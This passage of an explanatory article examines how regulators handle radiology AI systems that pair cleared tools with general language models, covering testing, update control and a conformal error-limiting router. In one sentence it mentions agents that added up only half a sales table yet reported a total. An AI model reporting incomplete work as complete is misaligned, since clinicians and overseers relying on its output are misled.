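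Products like Presto are harder to classify because their findings can come from several sources. The FDA's example starts with a radiologist's findings. The FDA also generally accepts results from devices as medical information if the devices are used as labelled. Findings from an uncleared open-source vision-language model fit neither description. The same drafting software could therefore raise different regulatory questions in two practices if they chose different models.

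The fourth condition reflects the FDA's concern about automation bias. The agency defines this as a human tendency, but a general model can also accept a tool's error. To review the basis for the draft paragraph independently, the radiologist would need to see the tool's original output alongside it. The FDA also recommends that software show when input data are missing or corrupted. The agents that added up half a sales table and reported a total would not have met this recommendation.

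### Updates and rules still in progress

AI products change more often than most medical devices. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets a manufacturer describe changes to an AI function in advance. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the covered changes without a new application for each one, as the law firm Ballard Spahr explains. Such a plan is better suited to a tool whose developer controls its retraining than to a drafting product built on another company's general model, which that company can replace with a version that behaves differently.

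Broader guidance on AI devices has moved slowly. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the FDA published a draft in January 2025 covering risks, data and user interfaces throughout a product's life cycle. An FDA guidance agenda includes the final version on its "B-list" of documents still to come.

In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to test them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the FDA's discussion paper rates risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. On those two scales, a general model that drafts a report for a radiologist carries less risk than one that orders a follow-up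 scan, even if both use the same tool. The Chamber supports the approach but wants refinements.

The agency received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible for safety because developers are best placed to evaluate their products. That position is reasonable for a finished product but harder to apply when a practice has chosen the models itself, since the practice may be the only party that knows the full combination.

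EU law deals with combinations more directly. Under the Medical Device Regulation, if a manufacturer intends a device for use with other equipment, the whole combination must be safe. A company that sells several approved devices together as a system must check that they are compatible. If any part lacks approval, or the combination doesn't fit the devices' original purposes, the law treats the system as a device in its own right. A commercial system in which an unapproved general model interprets scans would probably need assessment as a whole. A hospital that connects the parts for its own use may fall outside this rule, which covers systems placed on the market. The EU's AI Act will add requirements for risk management, record-keeping and human oversight to AI devices that need outside assessment, but not before August 2027.

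### The case for clearing the parts

Supporters of separate clearance can point to the number of possible combinations. A practice that needs ten tools and has three suitable products for each can assemble 59,049 different sets, even before it chooses a general model, and no regulator could review them all. If every update to any part required a new application for the whole system, practices might keep using outdated tools, which could also harm patients. Ferber and colleagues made a version of this argument for their oncology agent.

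Radiologists also combine tools that have not been tested together. *Taming AI Sprawl in Radiology* describes a chest CT for which one tool writes findings into the image archive, a second puts a risk score in its own worklist and a third requires a separate login. Each tool has its own definition of "urgent". A clearance study for one of them does not show how a radiologist will weigh all three. Requiring a test of the combination only when software does the combining would hold paired systems to a stricter standard than radiologists now face.

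### The case for testing the whole

The best counterargument is that systems built from the same tools can behave very differently depending on the general model. In the oncology study, replacing GPT-4 cut successful tool calls by more than half, and in the small radiology pilot, four Claude models differed widely in how often they adopted false results. More testing of the tools alone would not have revealed these differences.

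Radiologists vary too, as the mammography trials showed, but they have training, licences and years of supervised practice. They can also examine the scan when a tool's result looks wrong, whereas some general models receive only text. Changing the general model can alter every report in a hospital overnight.

The two positions are compatible if separate clearance is a minimum requirement for a tool and not evidence about the final answer. Tests of the combined system could then concentrate on the specific versions a practice intends to use. How much testing is necessary depends on how much the general model can change. If ordinary software copies a measurement into the report and the general model can't edit it, the tool's accuracy is much better evidence that the sentence containing the measurement is accurate.

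### What a test of the whole would need

The test should estimate performance at the prevalence found in practice. Measuring a sensitivity of about 90% to within three points requires 380 cancers. In breast screening, where about five women in 1,000 have cancer, it would take 76,000 ordinary examinations to include that many. Testers could instead collect the cancers separately to measure sensitivity, use consecutive ordinary patients to measure false alarms, and then combine the two rates at the real prevalence. This approach may work better for general models than for radiologists, because a model that handles each patient in a fresh session can't detect that the test contains unusually many cancers.

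The test also needs enough cases where the tool is wrong. A tool with 95% accuracy makes only about 50 errors in 1,000 cases. If the general model adopts half of them, the 95% interval for its adoption rate runs from about 36% to 64%. Narrowing that to five points either way takes about 380 errors, which means running about 7,700 ordinary cases. Planted errors are much easier to obtain, but real errors may be concentrated in difficult patients, so a good test would include both and report them separately.

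Frequent updates make retesting a large job. If a system has ten tools and one general model, and each changes four times a year, there are 44 updates to test each year. Running a reader study after each one would be impractical, but software can rerun the whole system on several thousand stored cases without radiologists. This weakens the claim that the system changes too often to be tested as a whole. The stored cases would need regular replacement, since developers could otherwise tune the system to them, deliberately or not.

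A simpler system is also easier to test. Bluethgen and colleagues, one of whom works at HOPPR, recommend fixed workflows for predictable tasks that need auditing, and agents with more autonomy only when the flexibility justifies the extra cost and risk. A fixed workflow calls the same tools in the same order for every patient, so testers can cover its possible paths far more thoroughly than an autonomous agent's.

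After release, a hospital could log each tool's output, the draft and the radiologist's final report. Frequent corrections would suggest a problem, but radiologists also accept wrong suggestions, so a low correction rate wouldn't prove that the drafts were accurate. To estimate how many errors reach the final report, a second radiologist could read a random sample of scans without seeing the draft. Even narrow tools often lack such checks. Dreyer's *NARROW VS GENERATIVE AI*, a set of slides published by the FDA, lists the monitoring of narrow medical AI as "none".

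### Setting a limit on errors

Another approach is to let software decide which answers the system may give without review. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this on chest X-rays in *CRC-Router*. Five neural networks score each X-ray for 14 findings. For each finding, the router uses a small network to estimate the chance that the answer is wrong, based on the five networks' average score, how uncertain they are, how much they disagree and how unusual the X-ray is. If the estimate is below a threshold, the router accepts the answer. Otherwise it escalates the case to a person or another model.

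The method sets the threshold with conformal risk control, which uses a separate set of n cases with known answers. It picks the highest threshold at which

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

where k is the number of wrong answers that the router would accept and α is the target. Li and colleagues set α at 5% and had about 14,000 X-rays for this step, so the router could accept just under 700 wrong answers per finding. On average, the error rate on new patients then stays within 5%, provided that they resemble the earlier ones as closely as if both groups had been drawn at random from the same source. A new scanner or a different patient population can break that condition.

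Accepting every answer gave an average error rate of 9.2%. The router accepted 91.3% of answers, which reduced accepted errors to 3.9% of all cases. Thirteen of the 14 findings met the target, and pneumothorax (air around the lung) missed it at 5.9%. A miss that large would be surprising with about 28,000 independent test X-rays, but some patients have several X-rays in the collection.

A 5% limit is less strict than it sounds because it applies to each finding separately. An average of 3.9% across 14 findings works out to about 0.55 accepted errors per X-ray. The limit also counts missed diseases and false alarms together, so for a disease that affects 2% of patients, a system that always answered "no" would meet the target while missing every case. For four of the findings, including an enlarged heart, the router accepted nearly everything and left the error rate unchanged.

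Li and colleagues also added the router to MedRAX, the chest X-ray agent described earlier. Without the router, MedRAX's general model decided which answers to accept.

| System and test set | Answers accepted | Accepted errors, as a share of all cases | Findings within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedRAX, NIH | 62.9% | 5.7% | 7 of 14 |
| MedRAX with router, NIH | 81.5% | 4.8% | 7 of 14 |
| MedRAX with router and the five networks, NIH | 91.3% | 3.8% | 13 of 14 |
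| MedRAX, CheXpert | 65.6% | 20.9% | 4 of 12 |
| MedRAX with router, CheXpert | 68.4% | 4.6% | 9 of 12 |

On CheXpert, errors fell from roughly 32% of accepted answers to 7%, which is strong evidence that the general model judged poorly when to trust its own system. The NIH results are more mixed. With MedRAX's original classifier, the router accepted many more answers and lowered the average error rate, but accepted errors for lung nodules rose from 2.0% to 7.0%.

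The study did not measure what happened to escalated cases, so the accuracy of the complete process is unknown. The limit also covers only the classifiers' answers about each finding, not the report a general model might write from them. A hospital could extend the method by scoring the statements in the final report. After each update, it could rerun the system on the same labelled X-rays and set a new threshold, as long as those X-rays still resembled those of its current patients.
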